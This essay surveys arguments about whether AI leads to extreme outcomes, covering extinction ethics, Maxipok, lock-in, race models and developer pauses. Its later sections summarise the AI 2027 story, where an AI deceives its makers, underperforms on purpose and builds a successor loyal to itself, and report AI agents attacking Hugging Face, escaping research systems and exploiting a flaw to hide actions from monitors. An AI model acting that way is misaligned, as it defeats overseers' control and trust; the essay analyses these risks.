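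Some writers rank astronomical suffering below extinction because extinction ends suffering as well as happiness. An empty universe contains nothing good or bad, so its value is zero, while a galaxy full of tormented minds has a negative value that gets worse the longer they live. By the same reasoning, a tyranny could be better or worse than extinction, depending on whether its subjects had lives worth living.

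The amount of suffering that would make a future worse than extinction depends on how heavily suffering counts against happiness. MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Better Futures* that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, given how uncertain people are about ethics. Suppose 10% of all experience is suffering and 90% is equally intense happiness. At a weight of 10, the suffering counts for 100 and the happiness for 90, so the future is worse than extinction. At a weight of 4, the suffering counts for only 40, so the same future is clearly good.

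MacAskill nevertheless suspects, though he is far from certain, that improving good futures should usually take priority over preventing astronomical suffering. He expects suffering to be less common than missed chances for happiness, and he notes that many people who work on preventing such suffering doubt whether they know how to do it. His argument is about where effort would do the most good, so someone could accept it and still believe that astronomical suffering is the worst possible outcome.

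### Do people who never exist count?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later people from existing. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many later people there could be. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and that 10^10 people could live around an average star, so 10^23 people could live there at once. If each lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If future people are simulations, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second, because he estimated that each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second and that simulating a human brain needs about 10^17.

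Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of 10 million years would remove 1% of a future that lasts a billion years, while extinction would remove all of it. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness should therefore accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This is the reasoning behind Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

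The conclusion depends on counting the creation of a happy person as a benefit, like helping someone who already exists. On a "person-affecting" view, morality is about people who are alive now or will exist anyway, so nobody loses out by never being conceived. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. That would be an enormous disaster, but he thought it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Speed also matters more on this view, because people alive today will die if life-saving technology takes too long.

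His 2026 paper works out what this view implies for superintelligence. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The formula also gives every year of life equal weight. If the value of a life instead grew with the square root of its length, the threshold would be 83%.

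When Bostrom includes the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, he finds that a delay of a few years is often best. He doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and he says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

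The formula leaves out the loss of all later generations. Anyone who cares even a little about whether humanity has a future should set the threshold lower, and someone who gives possible people the same weight as existing ones should set it far lower.

### Does value have an upper limit?

Even if future people count, a future with a thousand times as many happy people may not be a thousand times as good. Philosophers call the view that it would be a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could eventually reach 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, and a common-sense utopia confined to the Solar System would achieve far less.

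The linear view has a consequence that few people would accept. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be much better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. One way to avoid this is to say that value has a limit, so that extra happy people add less and less as the future approaches it. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with invented scores:

| Outcome | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
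| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If a view limits how good a future can be but not how bad, a very small risk of the worst future can outweigh everything else. Suppose the best feasible future scores 1, extinction scores 0 and the worst future scores −10,000. A 99.99% chance of the best and a 0.01% chance of the worst would have an expected score of 0.9999 − 1, or −0.0001, so extinction would be slightly better. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this tendency to favour extinction a problem for such views.

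They also argue that, on most views, a limit on value doesn't make a great future easier to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's share is tiny. Value would rise almost in a straight line over such a small range, so the view would work like a linear one.

The limit could instead apply only to what humanity adds. The result then depends on how one combines good and bad. If the limit applies to each separately, the value of the good in a huge civilisation levels off, and one star system's worth of suffering among all the settled galaxies is enough to keep the score below 0.5. If the limit applies to the good minus the bad, a great future is much easier to reach. Strangely, though, a future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equally intense misery would score 0, and adding a single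 common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that great futures are probably hard to reach. Their argument shows that it is difficult to write a formula on which common-sense utopia is nearly the best possible future. But the linear view requires accepting the 0.001% gamble, which is at least as hard to accept as the other results. Someone could reasonably be more confident that common-sense utopia would be superb than that any of these formulas is correct, and conclude that nobody has found the right one yet.

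### Would AI successors be a loss?

People also disagree about whether the end of the human species would be bad if AIs carried on in its place. Sienicki and Sienicki count the death of every human as extinction whatever comes afterwards, while Moorhouse and MacAskill count it as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. Tegmark's descendants scenario, in which robot children gradually replace people, is extinction by the first definition, but by the second only if the robots' existence has no moral value.

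Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), thinks that AIs or people enhanced by AI will inevitably take over from ordinary humans. He gives four reasons in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*: no single organisation or shared view governs humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton encourages people to be positive about this. He compares the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and the origin of life, and he says people can choose whether to be proud of AIs as their offspring or horrified by them.

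Countries with no shared government have still agreed to ban biological weapons, which weakens the first reason. Even if all four reasons are right, they don't make succession good, and Sutton accepts that it could go badly. Patel agrees that succession is coming but objects that kinship with our successors isn't enough to make it good. The Nazis were human, and people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He would rather try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton questions whether there are any values that everyone shares, though he agrees that change should be voluntary. Faggella interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a series on what would make an AI a "worthy successor", a phrase that implies some successors would not be worthy.

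Tegmark opposes replacing people with AI. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he told an audience in Lisbon that he was on "Team human" and would fight for his one-year-old son's right to a meaningful future. He named Sutton as one of a small minority who support building AGI even if it might replace people. When he asked who in the audience wanted AI that would replace people, he saw no raised hands.

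The show of hands is little evidence of whether the AIs' lives would be worth living, but it is relevant to whether anyone may impose the AIs on people who object. On a total view like the one in *Astronomical Waste*, conscious AIs with excellent lives could make up for the loss of humanity, just as future humans could, but on a person-affecting view they could not, because their happiness does nothing for the people they displace. Sutton's optimism is most convincing if the AIs are conscious, they have good lives, and people accept the change willingly, but none of his four reasons makes any of those conditions likely.

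## Must the outcome be one extreme or the other?

Hawking's "either the best, or the worst" is partly a claim that possible futures lie at the top or bottom of a scale of value, with hardly any in between. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi define a precise version of this claim, which they call Dichotomy, and argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

Suppose we score every possible future by how much value human-originating intelligent life adds to the universe. If Dichotomy is true, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one at low or near-zero value and one at some high value, and nothing anyone does can move a future outside them. The lower cluster is milder than Hawking's "worst" because it includes extinction but not astronomical suffering.

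Dichotomy matters because it would support Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If all futures that avoid catastrophe are about equally good, people can only improve the chance of getting one. If those futures vary a lot in value, people can also do good by improving the future they get, and Maxipok may recommend the wrong choice.

### When preventing extinction makes the future worse

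MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when small terrorist groups can make a disease that kills everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. Maxipok recommends forming the government. To show why that is a mistake, they split the effect of any action into two parts:

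ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- ΔEV is how much the action x raises expected value compared with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money they could have used.
- Px and Pb are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and with the baseline.
- Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future in each case if no catastrophe happens, on a scale where catastrophe is 0.

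The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's "existential impact", the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its "trajectory impact", the gain from making a surviving future better. In the world-government case, let the baseline be a world without the government and give its surviving future a value of 1. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

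The government prevents a 1% loss but causes a 5% loss, so it would be worth forming only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

The result also depends on the damage lasting. If the authoritarian period ended after a million years of a billion-year future, the average loss would be 0.005%, and the government would be well worth having. A defender of Maxipok could add that such a government might become a tyranny that nobody could remove, which would also be an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok wouldn't clearly favour the government. But the example requires only a permanent loss too small to count as an existential catastrophe, and Dichotomy rules out such losses.

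### Do good societies become ideal ones?

One reason to believe Dichotomy is that societies might converge. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough, while those further away escape. If every civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value went on to achieve 90%, few futures would end up in the middle.

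Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might discover what is good and not care. If moral knowledge does change what people want, he might avoid learning it to keep his current aims. He also has no rivals, so competition wouldn't force him in any direction.

A more technical argument for convergence is about how very rich people spend their money. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what he spends on himself and y is what he gives to moral causes. Each extra unit he spends on himself adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each unit he gives to moral causes adds the same amount. If f(x) = 20√x and g(y) = y, he spends the first 100 units on himself and gives away the rest. With 200 units he gives away half, and with a million he gives away 99.99%. If people become vastly richer, they might therefore give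 almost everything to moral causes, even if they care about them only a little today.

This shows at most that they would spend their wealth on something they never tire of, such as a longer life or galaxies collected like stamps. Spending from moral motives isn't necessarily good either, since someone might fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist. People who want to do whatever is right, and hold their present views loosely, may well agree more as they share evidence, but people devoted to a particular cause have no reason to.

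### A ceiling on good without a floor under bad

Dichotomy might also be true if value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. On one such view, the value of a future always rises with total wellbeing but levels off. Common-sense utopia, a happy and peaceful world of a hundred billion people, would then be nearly as good as any future could be.

The limit has to lie within a narrow range. If it is too high, many futures in which humanity survives will fall well short of it. If it is so low that the present world is already close to it, a long future can add little, which removes most of the reason to prevent extinction for the sake of that future.

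Suffering causes a worse problem. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which beings throughout the solar system live very long lives of excruciating pain. Someone can use a technology that will either end that civilisation painlessly before the pain begins or make this hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. That seems at least fairly plausible, and it implies that badness doesn't level off as goodness does. Terrible futures could then lie anywhere on a long scale below zero, and we would have no reason to expect them to cluster.

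As in Moorhouse and MacAskill's invented scores, a tiny risk of the worst future would then make extinction the better bet. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, so a chance of only about 1 in 10^22 that someone will fill them all with suffering would be enough. A theory that favours extinction can hardly support maxipok.

### Are the best uses of resources in a class of their own?

Even if societies differ and value has no limit, futures could still divide sharply if one use of matter and energy is enormously better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". If only pleasure is valuable, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation would achieve nearly all the value it could if it made valorium and almost none if it made anything else. Their threshold is that the near-best uses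 of resources must be at least a thousand times as valuable as the average of the other worthwhile uses.

The likely value of the future depends on what future people will probably do with their resources. Almost every possible use of resources is worthless, but that doesn't make a worthless future likely. General Motors reliably makes cars, even though almost every possible arrangement of metal is not a car.

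The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

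MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as anything people feel now, the three days would be better. Few people would find that obvious. Their imaginations may be too limited, because humans evolved to survive, and survival did not require the greatest joy that a mind can feel.

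MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right. The twofold gap in the survey is far smaller than a thousandfold one, but the survey covers only human brains.

### Divided resources and uncertain ethics

All this assumes that a civilisation uses all its resources in one way, but different groups may control different territories, and only some may care about what is truly valuable. If those groups hold 30% of the galaxies, the future achieves about 30% of its potential, even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else. Their share could be anything from 0 to 100%, and people can influence it even without preventing a catastrophe. Individuals might also split their wealth between good causes, mistaken causes and themselves.

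The argument is strongest when there are few groups. With millions of independent groups, the good and bad choices would average out, and most surviving futures would be about equally good. People could then do little to improve the future except make sure that humanity survives until the division, as Maxipok recommends. That average might be mediocre, though, so this case would support Maxipok but not Hawking's two extremes. The groups also might not be independent. If they all inherited one moral mistake from twenty-first-century Earth, the average would fall.

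Moral uncertainty also weakens Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a moral theory on which 2% of futures are middling, and a 50% chance to one on which 60% are. They should expect 31% of futures to be middling.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that a theory should count for more because more is at stake if it is true, as with theories on which valorium exists. They think this argument proves too much. If a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest gets extra weight, a theory with a factor of 100,000 should get more, and one with a factor of ten billion more still. Unless confidence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the least believable theory always gets the most weight and the expected value has no limit. The argument is weak because there is no agreed way to compare stakes across moral theories, though a better method could revive it.

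### Is Maxipok only a rule of thumb?

One reader replied that MacAskill and Assadi had misunderstood Maxipok, which Bostrom offered as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be more or less useful than the alternatives, but not true or false, and a single failure doesn't show that another rule would do better.

MacAskill and Assadi argue against a strong version of Maxipok, which holds that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall must also be almost as close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe. A weaker version might be enough in practice. Perhaps most permanent mistakes would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. Maxipok would then be good advice most of the time, despite exceptions like the world government.

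Maxipok also has a political advantage, because the United States, China and Russia could agree not to end the world far more easily than they could agree on which values should shape it. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on a wider set of "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital minds, the ownership of space and the institutions in place when AGI arrives. They don't show that working on this longer list would achieve more than following Maxipok. The reply therefore succeeds in defending Maxipok as a habit, but it gives no reason to think that the outcome must be extreme.

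### How a middling outcome could last

A middling future might still be a temporary stage on the way to something much better or worse. Past empires and religions rose and fell, and people who expect this pattern to continue often conclude that only extinction has permanent effects. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that history could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles into a slot.

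He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if there is real uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The feature need not be very good or very bad, so a decent society with a serious moral blind spot could lock in as firmly as a tyranny.

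Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how AGI could make this possible. A dominant government could write a constitution and train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. The government could then give the AGI control of the police and the army, or make all their robots obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check whether they still followed their first instructions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's AIs were loyal to the treaty.

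Other technologies would remove other causes of change. Leaders might never die. Parents and governments might choose the values of the next generation, which would make rebellion unlikely even without surveillance. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them for as long as the stars last.

The process could begin before any of this technology exists. Rulers who are secure for 10 years might use the time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such steps would add up to more than 10,000 years, but if each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be about 35%. So the rulers' hold on power would have to become more secure with each step, which is plausible if AI keeps improving their tools, but not certain. An AGI that enforces a constitution would also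 keep facing situations its drafters never imagined, and its understanding of words such as "freedom" might drift even if it always followed the text faithfully.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that drop to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His estimate is a personal judgement and depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

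He also doubts that extinction is as distinct an outcome as it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did at about 50%. If both chances were 50%, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time, so outcomes in the lower of the two clusters may vary more than they seem to.

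### The case for AI as normal technology

The arguments so far all accept that AI could soon give someone extraordinary power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this, and so expect an outcome between the two extremes. They think AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything over decades while people and institutions adapted.

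The argument depends on the steps between a discovery and its effects, which *Lab vs. Life* lists as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor built on them as an example of innovation. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to write simple apps. Diffusion also requires organisations, laws and habits to change, which better models can't bring about on their own.

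In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Prospect reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but that the Mayo Clinic now employs 55% more radiologists than it did then and uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology.

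Slow diffusion gives people time to notice and respond to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and adapt, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse. They expect even self-improving AI to meet external limits, such as regulation and the pace at which organisations change. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

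The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six parts of the "normal technology" thesis, including slow diffusion, the "speed limits" on AI progress, and the claim that developers can keep AI under control without aligning it. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises the simpler objection that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because something unprecedented could also arrive gradually. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be recognisable in 2035.

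The objection about gradual effects is a good one, and it limits what the thesis can show about Hawking's claim. Factories and cars spread over decades and still changed the climate. People could also lose their influence gradually while every institution seemed to work as usual. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. Someone could accept everything they predict for the next few decades and still expect an extreme outcome later.

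Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objects that humans never evolved to forecast accurately, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they are comparing AI with people who have training, data and computers. Their second prediction covers only persuasion against people's own interests, so an AI that won more debates than any human, or raised more money for charity, would be alarming but wouldn't necessarily prove them wrong.

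### How the thesis has fared in 2026

By May 2026, Thompson was treating "is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). The year's evidence supports some parts of the thesis that AI is normal and weighs against others.

The claim about slow diffusion has held up best, since AI's effects are still harder to find in real-world data than in test scores. Anthropic's large revenue shows that customers want the technology, but not how far they have reorganised their work around it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by diffusion.

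In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That claim looks much weaker now that METR has credited AI with most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement, though the estimate is uncertain. AI research is unusual because the companies that invent the tools are also the first to use them, and they don't have to wait for hospitals, courts or regulators to adapt. Progress inside a few companies could therefore be very fast even if AI spreads slowly everywhere else. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, and that it would then probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

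Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts against that. They could reply that better use of ordinary security would have prevented the attack. But it happened even though OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI developers in the world, had the money and the motive to take those precautions.

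## How does racing change the odds?

A developer with plenty of money may still skimp on precautions, because they take time and a rival might finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure, in which the danger depends on the number of teams, how much they dislike losing to one another, and what they know.

### A race in which safety slows you down

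Suppose *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

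Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score. If μ is 10, teams usually differ in skill by several points, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, a reckless team can beat almost any careful one.

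Armstrong and colleagues first assume that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A company could be in this position if it knew its budget and staff but not how hard the remaining problems are. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own working AI to a rival's by *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
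- The team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep lowering their safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when the two are equal, which gives:

*s* = μ/(*n* × *e*), or 1 if that is larger than 1

At this point, called a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, two teams choose a safety level of 1 and there is no disaster.

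The teams gain nothing by taking these risks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With five teams and *e* = 1, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and, if it wins, a 20% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.04. If all five took every precaution, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, five times as high. But if only one team took every precaution, it would need a capability more than 0.8 above every other team's to win, which would happen in fewer than one in 10,000 races.

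### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. They compared total ignorance with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
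| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If teams know only their own capability, the weakest take the biggest risks, so the winner is reckless whenever all the teams are weak.

If every team knows how capable all the teams are, the danger depends on the gap between the first team and the second. A leader that is ahead by Δ can set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

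The finding complicates the case for developers being more open. In its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI promised to publish a measure of its models' capabilities, which would bring the industry closer to the right-hand column of the table. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and real developers could agree to slow down only if they could check on one another. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build. OpenAI also complained that it doesn't know its rivals' safety standards, a problem that can't arise in the model because every team can work out how careful the others will be.

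### How far to trust the model

The directions in the table are more believable than the percentages, because the percentages depend on μ, which nobody knows how to measure for the real industry. In the model, each team chooses once and never sees a rival slow down, so none can reward another's restraint. All teams have the same level of enmity, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The model also counts any AI that works as a success, even if its owner then uses it to rule everyone else.

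Adding teams can make the race slightly safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, rather than choosing once. The danger depends on how far the leading AI is past a safety threshold that also advances. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can settle into a stable pattern of either permanent racing or a slower pace that safety work can match. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour the slower pace. However, the firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI at full speed.

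A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows why people disagree about what kind of problem a race is. Two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe, and *p* is the chance that being unsafe ends in disaster. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
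| Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever *p* is above about 13%. But until *p* reaches 51.5%, each developer gets more by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up unsafe, as in a prisoner's dilemma. From 51.5% to 92.1%, each developer does best by matching its rival. In this range, often called a trust dilemma, both can be safe if each expects the other to be. Above 92.1%, being safe is better whatever the rival does.

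These thresholds depend on how much winning is worth. If beating a safe rival were worth only 10% more than both developers being safe, the first threshold would be about 9% instead of 51.5%. A safe developer in this game also keeps its 5.4 points when its rival has a disaster, so the game is a better model of a disaster that ruins one company than of one that causes human extinction.

### Ten people vote on the future

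*AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, works through a race in much more detail. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 doing research, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Tests then suggest that Agent-4 is deceiving its makers and deliberately underperforming on some tasks. The New York Times reports this in October, Congress demands answers, and a committee of company executives and government officials takes charge. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down, knowing that a Chinese project is close behind.

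In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 continues its research and designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to people. AI then directs a huge expansion of robot manufacturing. TBPN Digest's *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) compares this expansion to American bomber production in the Second World War, which went from nothing to one aircraft an hour in three years. Once there are enough robots that the AI no longer needs people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon and sends self-copying probes into space.

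In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The government gathers the country's AI computing power in one project and brings in outside researchers. They switch to AI designs that reason in text people can read, so they can catch misalignment early. The superintelligence the project builds is aligned with the committee. In both endings, China doesn't slow down and its AI is misaligned.

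Two committee members could have reversed the vote by changing their minds. *AI 2027* therefore illustrates Hawking's claim that the outcome is undecided well, but it is weak evidence for that claim, because its authors chose where the two endings diverge. They wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then added a more hopeful one from nearly the same premises. They call much of the work guesswork and say it is a prediction, not a recommendation.

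Some critics think only the race ending is realistic, because the slowdown needs so much luck. The committee has to discover the deception in time, fix a problem that nobody has solved, and stay ahead of a country that never slowed down. If it fails at any of these, voting to slow down may only postpone the race ending.

The slowdown ending isn't obviously good, either. In their introduction to the same team's later work, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the slowdown ending, a small committee controls an obedient superintelligence, as in Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario. The vote to slow down addresses alignment but doesn't settle who may give the AI orders.

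The story also has OpenBrain dominating the American race, but at the start of 2026 several real companies were competing for the lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reflects this, with two American rivals each only a month behind the leader. By the logic of the race model, such a small lead leaves much less room for caution. A committee that wanted to slow down would also have to persuade the other companies, or have the power to stop them.

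The US vice-president, JD Vance, read the story. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Kokotajlo's team now recommends a verified slowdown by the US and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is much like the leader in the race model, which takes only the precautions that its lead allows.

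Developers nevertheless held back several times that year. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of the company's lead of several months. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

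Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Eight days later, OpenAI had to pause training again because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During that time, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

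Outside reviewers, METR and the safety group Redwood Research, reported other problems, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

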